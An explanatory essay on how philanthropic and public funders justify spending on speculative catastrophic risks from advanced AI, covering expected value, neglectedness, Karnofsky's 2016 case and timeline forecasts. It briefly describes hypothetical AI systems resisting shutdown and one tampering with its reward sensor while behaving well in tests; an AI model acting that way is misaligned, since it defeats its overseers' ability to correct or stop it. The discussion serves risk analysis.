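# How funders justify prioritising speculative risks from advanced AI under deep uncertainty

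## What funders must justify, and what deep uncertainty means

Foundations, donor funds and some public bodies pay for work intended to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The money supports technical safety research, policy research, and training for people who want to enter either field. No such catastrophe has happened, and many people doubt that one will. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the practice to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005 with the help of a few private donors. Larger donations began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, soon became the field's main funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023.

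Every such funder has a limited budget and other uses for it. Funders call the problem areas that compete for this money causes. Examples are malaria, farm animal welfare and catastrophic risk from AI. Coefficient Giving funds all three, so it must decide how to divide its budget among them. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger credits its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives. That number is an estimate, but it is based on interventions whose effects researchers have measured. For AI, Berger cites the growth of the field rather than an estimate of lives saved. One example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100, and over 80% of its alumni reportedly work full-time in AI safety and security.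 These figures show that the grant helped to build a profession, but not whether that profession has made a catastrophe less likely.

A speculative risk is a possible harm that has never happened at the scale feared, so nobody can estimate its probability from a record of past events. The harm most often discussed is a global catastrophe, one large enough to damage human welfare worldwide, with human extinction as the extreme case. Many of the feared scenarios involve misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

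Two kinds of support for such a fear recur throughout the debate. A conceptual argument reasons from premises about how agents, incentives or technologies work. One such argument is that a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Empirical evidence consists of experiments, measurements, recorded incidents and historical frequencies, such as a count of how often AI models resist shutdown in a test. The shutdown argument covers systems that do not exist yet, but it depends on its premises. The count is solid evidence about the models tested and weaker evidence about their successors.

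To compare a measured benefit with a speculative one, funders usually start from expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that $10 million can buy either of two grants (the numbers are invented):

- Malaria grant: a probability of 1 × 2,000 lives saved = 2,000 lives.
- AI grant: a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people = 8,000 lives.

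On these numbers, the AI grant has four times the expected value of the malaria grant. If the true probability is 1 in 10 million, the AI grant's expected value falls to 800 lives and the malaria grant is much better. The decision depends entirely on which probability is right, and no experiment can distinguish between them.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists and decision theorists distinguish several ways of not knowing the future. One is risk in the narrow sense, where the probabilities are known. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 70 black ones, the chance of drawing red is 30%. An insurer with decades of records on house fires knows the probabilities nearly as well. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) recounts that psychologists have built much of their research on judgement around such tasks, because a known answer lets them score people's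 reasoning. People do badly even on these tasks. They look for information that confirms what they already believe, and they adjust too little when the evidence contradicts it.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, applies when the probabilities are unknown. For example, everyone may know that an urn holds red and black balls and agree on the rules of the draw, but nobody knows the proportion of each colour.

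Deep uncertainty goes further because the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. In the urn example, they disagree about what the urn contains besides balls, how the draw works, and how bad it would be to draw red.

Malaria prevention is close to a case of risk, whereas catastrophe from AI is deeply uncertain on all three counts. Researchers have disagreed about how to model the problem since the field began. According to Campos and Schiff, the early researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought that aligning a highly capable AI with human values was extremely difficult and that progress would at some point accelerate sharply. A later group around Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky expected more gradual progress and a more manageable technical problem.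 These views lead to different grants. People who hold the second view are more inclined to fund safety research on current language models, in the hope that later models will automate that research. Some who hold the first want to halt advanced development until a technical solution is in sight.

Human extinction would be unique and irreversible, so funders have no series of past cases from which to estimate its probability. If the catastrophe never happens, a funder will struggle to tell whether its grants prevented it or whether it was never going to happen. Environmental funders can track water quality or carbon dioxide emissions, but AI risk funders rely on indirect indicators. Campos and Schiff point out that the choice of indicator depends on a view about which developments raise or lower the risk.

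The parties also disagree about values, particularly how much a funder should care about people not yet born, which matters greatly when one possible outcome is extinction. This disagreement has become political. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with given resources, including its attempts to compare the value of future and present people. Many AI risk funders have ties to the movement.

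Funders in this field can be unsure whether a grant helps or harms. Funders of malaria programmes may find that a grant achieved less than they hoped, but they rarely have to ask whether it made malaria worse. Open Philanthropy once gave $30 million to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Critics argue that the money sped up AI progress and so raised the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere a little later, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the AI safety community, closed one of its core programmes over serious doubts about whether the programme's effects had been good or bad.

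Some parts of the question are clearer than others, because people can check forecasts of AI capabilities within months. Berger, who was initially sceptical of his colleagues' AI work, wrote in March 2026 that those who expected rapid progress had predicted recent years much better than he had. He added that new models were reaching benchmarks faster than most domain experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) had predicted. Checking such forecasts helps a funder estimate when powerful systems will arrive, but it is much less useful for estimating what those systems will do or which grants would change that. Funders can still make estimates under deep uncertainty, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for how far a decision should rely on them.

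### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Before estimating the value of any single grant, many funders compare whole causes by three criteria. Importance is how much is at stake. Neglectedness is how little others do about it. Tractability is how far extra money can help. People often use them as a loose checklist, but with suitable definitions they multiply into the quantity a funder wants:

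good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The first factor is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the units and leaves good per dollar. Suppose a problem kills a million people and the world spends $100 million a year on it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 lives. If 1% more money, or $1 million, solves 0.1% of it, that saves 1,000 lives at $1,000 each. If the world were already spending $1 billion a year, with everything else unchanged, the same 1% increase would cost $10 million, or $10,000 per life saved. An extra dollar would do a tenth as much good, even though the problem was just as important and tractable.

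For a catastrophe that may never happen, "solving 1% of the problem" means removing 1% of the existing probability, and importance, the formula's first factor, is that probability multiplied by the damage. The formula therefore depends on the disputed probability but provides no way to estimate it. It also holds only for small changes in spending and assumes that new money adds to similar existing efforts. That assumption may not hold in a young field, where the first funder may have to create the organisations that later money will support.

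A consideration like neglectedness applies to individual grants, as Campos and Schiff illustrate with a researcher called Alice. The effect of funding Alice is the difference between the world with her project and the world without it. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, they would probably find her results anyway, so the difference is small however good her work is.

Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar in each of its funds. If another dollar would do more good in one fund than in the others, money should move there until the difference is gone. Each grant must then meet a minimum expected return per dollar. Berger notes a weakness in this method. Many of the organisation's best grants far exceeded that minimum, but only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the grantee themselves, so a comparison of existing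 proposals would have missed them.

### Money spent, committed, pledged and projected

The sums funders have given out are small compared with those in the headlines. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and more than $8 billion since 2014 according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. Its grants for technical AI safety came to $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, which excludes its work on AI policy. In July 2026, Observer reported, it committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which held about $10 billion in November 2025. Other private donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype,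 who funds research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, whose AI2050 fellowships cover AI research more broadly.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer on paper. It held $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly all of it equity in OpenAI or rights to shares, and gave about $41 million in grants that year, roughly one four-thousandth of its assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports these figures from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. Giving has since picked up. In the most recent eight months of 2026, the foundation approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Only part of this giving concerns catastrophe. The foundation lists "AI Resilience" as one of three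 initial programmes, alongside one on life sciences and curing diseases, and in May 2026 it set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to put 5% of its shares into a new fund and says it may add 2% each time its value rises by half. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the November 2026 share listing. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates for the rest: about $80 billion in the fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges, and $53 billion that the company would add to match them. The fund, the founders' pledges and the matching programme together cover roughly a fifth of Anthropic's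 shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

Funders should not plan on these amounts as if they were cash. In October Olson estimated that the Anthropic fund would be worth $100 billion if the company listed at $2 trillion. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, which cut the estimate by a quarter within weeks. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some donations will go into accounts from which donors recommend grants later. How the money will be used is also undecided. Anthropic gives help for workers unsettled by AI as an example of what its fund could support, while TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and organisations with ties to effective altruism.

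The most speculative figure comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who projected in May 2026 that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, for all causes. If 1% of that went to technical AI safety, that would be $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on it in 2025. The argument from neglectedness, which was strong when hardly anyone funded the field, would then be much weaker. Tractability, however, may have increased. Berger writes that better AI models have made experimental safety work easier, and that the field now lacks money and people more than promising research directions.

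### The chain of claims

A funder that moves money from malaria to AI risk commits itself to five claims:

1. The dangerous capability will arrive, and soon enough for today's grants to matter.
2. An AI system with that capability could cause a catastrophe, through misalignment or through human misuse.
3. The probability of this is high enough to take seriously in a budget.
4. Money can lower that probability, and the grant in question will not raise it.
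5. No other use of the same money would do more good.

The funder does not have to prove the first four claims beyond doubt, because expected value gives weight to unlikely outcomes. But the probabilities multiply, so doubt about any one claim lowers the result. Suppose a funder puts the chance that the capability arrives at 80%, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, if it does arrive, at 5%. The total risk is 4%. If a $10 million grant removes one part in 100,000 of that risk, it saves 3,200 lives in expectation, against 2,000 for the invented malaria grant above. If the funder lowers the 5% to 2%, which is well within the range over which informed people disagree, the AI grant saves only 1,280. If the fourth claim is wrong and the grant speeds up dangerous development, the expected value turns negative, and a larger estimate of the risk makes the grant look worse.

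The fifth claim is comparative, so evidence about AI alone cannot establish it. A funder might accept that AI could kill billions of people and that research could help prevent this, but still find that the next $10 million would do more against engineered pandemics, or that other donors are about to fill the funding gap in AI safety.

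## How funders have stated the case since 2016

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, one of the fullest arguments any funder has made for spending on AI risk. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, ran the foundation at the time and had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He announced that AI would get more senior staff time that year than any other cause, and defended the choice on grounds of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Of the five claims in the chain above, he attached a number only to the first, that the capability will arrive.

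### The probability of transformative AI

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky (2016) added more concrete tests in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AI would probably qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people. It would also qualify if it could do all the work human scientists do to develop another technology that then transformed the world. A system could pass either test without being conscious.

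Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident it would arrive at 1% or more. The difference matters to a funder because a grant is worth a tenth as much at 1% as at 10%.

Outsiders could check little of this. In the survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky found most useful, respondents estimated the year by which there would be a 10% chance of AI that does most jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff, and he relied more on many conversations he had not documented. He conceded that he could not expect to convince readers on this point.

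### The kinds of risk and their importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but he distinguished three kinds of risk:

- Misuse: AI could speed up the development of very powerful technologies, which authoritarians or terrorists could use to do lasting damage to the whole world.
- Accidents: a capable system could pursue a goal that its programmers specified badly, or fail to notice that its circumstances had changed.
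- Gradual social effects: automation could increase inequality and leave many people with worse jobs.

He illustrated an accident with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the highest numerical reward. DeepMind had used it to train a program to play Atari games, with the game score as the reward. The program could get a high score only by playing well, but a more capable system that could act in the world might alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum, and then stop anyone from switching the system off or repairing it. Such a system might behave well in every test, because this strategy becomes available only once it has wide access to the world.

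Karnofsky gave gradual social effects a lower priority. He expected them to develop slowly enough for society to respond, thought them unlikely to amount to a global catastrophe, and believed other people already gave them more attention. He called the ranking tentative. Someone who thinks societies respond badly to slow harms could apply the same three criteria and reach the opposite ranking.

Karnofsky based the case for importance on the size of the stakes. Open Philanthropy had already looked at US policy changes that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He judged that the stakes in transformative AI were so much higher that they more than made up for there being only a 10% chance of its arriving in time to matter. He could think of no other development as likely to change the world as much over the same period.

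This comparison discounts the stakes for the chance that transformative AI arrives, but not for the chance that a catastrophe follows. Karnofsky gave no probability for the second, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, because people would take precautions. If a catastrophe followed in 5% of cases, as in the invented example above, the total risk would be 0.5%, and the stakes would have to be 200 times as high to compensate, rather than ten times. They may well be, if human extinction is among the outcomes. But readers have to make that argument themselves, and also estimate how much of the risk a grant could remove.

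### Whether early research could be useful

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. His doubts went back to his review of the Singularity Institute, then the name of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals match human values, before anyone built a system much more intelligent than people. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

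Karnofsky thought the plan was dangerous even on its own terms. If 100 of the world's most qualified people checked the theory before the institute switched on its AI, he still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

Karnofsky also doubted that advanced AI would need goals of its own. He called a program like Google Maps a tool, because it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected the same of advanced AI. People could then use it to solve any remaining safety problems, and earlier theory would be obsolete. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also put the chance at over 90% that the institute's distinction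 between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the goal was so important. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a large enough promised payoff outweighs any degree of implausibility. Yudkowsky also rejected it. Karnofsky objected to the institute and its methods, but he already considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause.

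By August 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff no longer expected early work to be meaningless, but they feared it might be redundant, because other people would do the most important research once the danger was closer and easier to understand. They described this concern in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a "shallow investigation" whose title Karnofsky reused the next year. But they also noted that a research field takes years to mature and that some of the work would help with nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

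In 2016 Karnofsky gave two reasons for changing his mind about technical research. Conversations about open problems had persuaded him that there was useful work to do however long transformative AI took to arrive. He had also come to think that it might arrive within 20 years, in which case it would be more likely to be built with methods like current ones.

The case depends heavily on the second reason, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose research done now has a 20% chance of being useful if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and a 1% chance if it arrives later. If the probability of early arrival is 10%, the overall chance of being useful is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. About 70% of that comes from the early scenario, so a funder can sensibly plan for early arrival while thinking it unlikely. If the probability is 1%, the overall chance falls to about 1.2%, and only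 about a sixth of that comes from the early scenario.

Daniel Dewey (2017), the foundation's programme officer for AI, turned this reasoning into a test for grants in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He asked whether a piece of work would be useful if AI with roughly human abilities arrived within about 20 years. He reported that the problem looked more tractable than it had a year earlier, because it had been easier than he expected to interest academic researchers in safety. The foundation had made large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and was planning a fellowship for doctoral students. It was much less sure how to build a field of experts on AI strategy and policy, because no academic discipline trained people with the right mix of skills.

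Dewey's plan also made progress easier to measure, because a funder can count how many good researchers enter a field but cannot run several experiments on the long-term course of civilisation. He admitted that growing the field might be the wrong strategy.

### How to read the silence of experts

In 2012 few computer scientists shared the institute's fears, and Karnofsky counted this against the institute. He assumed that any important topic has experts, so computer scientists' lack of interest probably meant that they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to publish them. He guessed that one of these counterarguments was the distinction between tools and agents.

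Karnofsky described how he lost confidence in this explanation in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks of advanced AI, or afraid of looking unserious, and seemed to have no concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a detailed argument that highly capable AI could escape human control. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a real problem. None of the AI researchers Karnofsky read used the tool argument. He had also learned that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools.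 By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the risks of advanced AI.

Before publishing the 2016 case, Open Philanthropy looked for sceptics among AI researchers it did not already know well. It requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by then, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. However, most had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent researchers whom the staff thought might be very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were confidential, so outsiders could not judge the objections. The conversations are decent evidence that AI researchers did not share some well-known refutation, but much weaker evidence that the risk was real, because most of the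 researchers had thought little about it.

Open Philanthropy sometimes treated experts' behaviour as a reason to work on AI risk whether or not the experts seemed worried about it. In early 2015 many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure whether the signatories were worried about losing control of AI. If they were, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. The staff also saw a reason to prepare for the risk if the researchers had signed without meaning to endorse the concern, because they thought this showed that the people best placed to examine the risk were not engaging with it. On this reasoning, only a good published rebuttal could have counted against the risk. Open Philanthropy looked for rebuttals and found the ones it read largely unconvincing.

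Besides his changed view of AI risk, Karnofsky (2016) reported in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gained respect for the effective altruism community and more faith in projects that rest on reasoning rather than quick feedback. He acknowledged that these changes had partly driven one another. They are therefore not three independent reasons to trust the result.

His own list of reservations included the danger of an echo chamber, in which close advisers and effective altruists reinforced each other's views. He also thought that:

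- his estimate of when transformative AI might arrive was highly debatable;
- companies and researchers might cover all the important safety work without philanthropic help;
- planning for such a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile;
- truly catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent;
- publicity about the risks could produce exaggerated news coverage and then premature regulation.

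A funder making the case today could copy most of this list, though some of the doubts have aged better than others.

### The 2016 premises ten years on

The forecast covers the 20 years to 2036, so nobody can score it yet. Even then, a claim of "at least 10%" would be hard to refute, since it is compatible with the event not happening. But recent progress has been faster than most forecasters expected, which makes 10% look too low rather than too high.

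Karnofsky's belief that the risks did not apply to the AI systems of the day is clearly out of date. Events have also gone against the tool argument. Developers now build agents on purpose, because customers want systems that carry out tasks as well as advise on them. A systems administrator who commented on the 2012 review had predicted something like this from experience. The commenter would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

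Early technical safety work has proved relevant in at least one important case, despite fears that it would not. In 2017 Dewey highlighted joint research by the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which people rated a system's behaviour and the system learned from the ratings. Developers later used versions of this method to train ChatGPT and other chatbots, which is good evidence that safety research can apply to much more capable systems. The case does little to show that philanthropy was needed, because companies did the work and, as Dewey said, Open Philanthropy had no direct role in it. The method also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell, which may have sped up the development that worried the funders.

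Coefficient Giving has abandoned its predecessor's reluctance about policy. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that regulation would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and he suggested funding analysts who might end up arguing against it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps that Coefficient Giving's staff want someone to fill. Karnofsky's view was about the AI systems of 2016, so the two positions are compatible, but a funder can no longer use his case to argue for staying out of politics.

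His low ranking of gradual social effects has softened but not reversed. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving programme on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving expects to spend many times more on AI as a whole.

### Whether the field is still neglected

Neglectedness has changed the most. In its 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy could list only a few small groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised $1.24 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute spent about $1 million a year. Elon Musk's $10 million, spread over a three-year programme, added a little over $3 million a year. Researchers had requested nearly $100 million from that programme, which suggested they had far more ideas than money. In 2015 Karnofsky worried that the publicity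 that had convinced him had also convinced other donors, but two years later Dewey had still not seen many enter the field.

Coefficient Giving's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it expects to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone. That is nearly 180 times the roughly $5.6 million a year on the 2015 list. An extra $1 million would have increased the field's resources by about 18% then, but increases them by at most 0.1% now. Under the formula from the previous section, a dollar does as much good as before only if importance and tractability together have risen about 180-fold. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the $1 billion covers a wider range of work than the 2015 figures and the formula is unreliable for a field that hardly exists. But no plausible correction would make it true again that almost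 nobody funds this work.

Coefficient Giving nevertheless calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". Its staff say they can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. One reason is that Good Ventures is badly placed to support some areas and organisations, so the largest donor can leave a grant unfunded even when the field has plenty of money. Coefficient Giving's estimate calls for some caution because it advises other donors and wants more of them to join, but few organisations have seen more grant applications in this field.

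People now seem to be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's staff believe that most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them, mainly because nobody promising has applied to run one. The organisation is also short of staff to find and assess grants, as Karnofsky was in 2016, when he complained that AI offered few opportunities ready for funding. A donor arguing from neglectedness should therefore name a specific gap and explain why existing funders will not fill it.

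### The grounds other funders give

EA Funds, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, has created a new fund to address this shortage. Its Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 when the managers decided to step back. In *Closing the LTFF*, they explained that donors had trusted them personally to use the money as intended. The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, makes grants of mostly $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* calls this approach "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". The fund expects much more money to reach the field soon and wants new organisations to exist by then. This argument assumes the risk is important and is mostly about timing. If the money does not arrive, many of the new organisations will struggle to grow. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the new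 fund launched in August 2026 and the charity has not yet evaluated it.

The OpenAI Foundation bases its case on harms that are already visible. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that its AI Resilience programme would begin where concerns about AI's impact were "already apparent", and he named biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who heads the programme, later added cybersecurity. By then the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

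In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba argues from earlier technologies. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants and fire departments, and electricity killed workers and bystanders until people introduced insulated wires, circuit breakers and safety codes. He expects AI to need similar protections, but within years instead of decades or millennia. He also writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, and that the foundation now sees this as only part of the task.

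This argument has an advantage over Karnofsky's, because a donor can accept it without believing any particular probability of extinction. It supports work on cyberattacks and child safety well, since society can learn and recover from these problems. It is less convincing for the worst outcomes. People made fire and electricity safer largely by learning from accidents, and nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. The foundation also has a conflict of interest, since nearly all its wealth is tied to OpenAI's shares. However, Paul Christiano, who has a long record in safety research, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Karnofsky had listed Christiano's ideas about alignment among the promising directions in 2016.

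Some funding is public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute reasons, much as Karnofsky does, that highly capable systems could act in ways people cannot control and that research on preventing this is not keeping up with AI development. A government has a further reason to fund this research because protecting its citizens is already part of its job, and it does not have to show that the research does more good than malaria prevention.

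In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur and Ford, committed $500 million over five years. It is concerned with the effects of AI on work, education, culture and democracy, and with the power of a few companies to decide how the technology develops. These are largely the gradual social effects that Karnofsky ranked lower, and a donor can support the work without accepting any forecast of transformative AI.

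### Whether speculative risks distract from present ones

Many people who care about present harms object to AI risk funding because, they argue, talk of extinction draws attention, money and political effort away from problems such as biased algorithms and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

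Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more. This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so one fear must displace another. It also gives some support to Karnofsky's concern about publicity, since alarming headlines changed what people feared.

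The experiments do not settle what happens to legislators' time or charitable budgets, both of which are limited. Whether AI risk grants take money from work on present AI harms depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Coefficient Giving weighs AI against its other causes, such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so those are the most likely to lose money. But the objection may well be right about a foundation with a fixed budget for technology and society.

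## Deciding which future AI capabilities to assume

The funder's argument begins with the claim that someone will build an AI system with a dangerous capability, which nobody has done yet, soon enough for today's grants to matter. A grant to stop AI from taking control away from people is useful only if someone builds a system able to do that. If the grant needs ten years to produce results and the system arrives in five, the money is wasted.

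A funder needs a probability for each period, not just a single date. Two funders may both think advanced AI is as likely as not to arrive by 2040, but disagree about how likely it is to arrive by 2030. A funder who sees a 25% chance by 2030 has good reason to pay for safety work that researchers can finish in two years, while for one who sees only a 3% chance, training doctoral students looks better.

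Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy paid its own staff to produce three detailed forecasts but adopted none of them as official. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* explains that the foundation has no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree.

### A prior from the history of technology

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much labour and computing power went into the field, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability the person should give to AGI by 2036, which is also the last year of Karnofsky's 2016 forecast.

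He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After N failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the chance is therefore 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

When N is zero, the rule gives even odds that researchers would build AGI in their first year, which is too high. Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a much smaller first-trial probability, 1/X. In the version he preferred, the chance of success in the next trial after N failures is 1/(X + N). With X = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4%.

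Davidson's method has three other inputs: the year in which serious research began, how quickly failures should lower the estimate, and what counts as a trial. Defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years raises the estimate from 4% to 8%, and defining it as an increase in the computing power used for training raises it to 15%. These estimates are higher because both quantities were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many trials. Davidson averaged the versions by intuition, kept a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

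The first-trial probability is the weakest input. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with loose categories, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objected that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. The objection is fair, so 8% can't be treated as a measurement. Even so, decades of failure are only weak evidence against AGI, so anyone who put the chance by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The method also ignores what AI systems can do, which is now most of the evidence.

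### The computation needed to match a brain

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used technical evidence in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

For the first step, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There are several ways to count this, so she used six and weighted them. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training PaLM, a large language model Google released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

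| Anchor | Assumed training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
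| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. "Feedback" here means roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra considered this amount the largest uncertainty in her estimate, since plausible values run from one second to 32 years.

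For the second step, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that developers would double their spending every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

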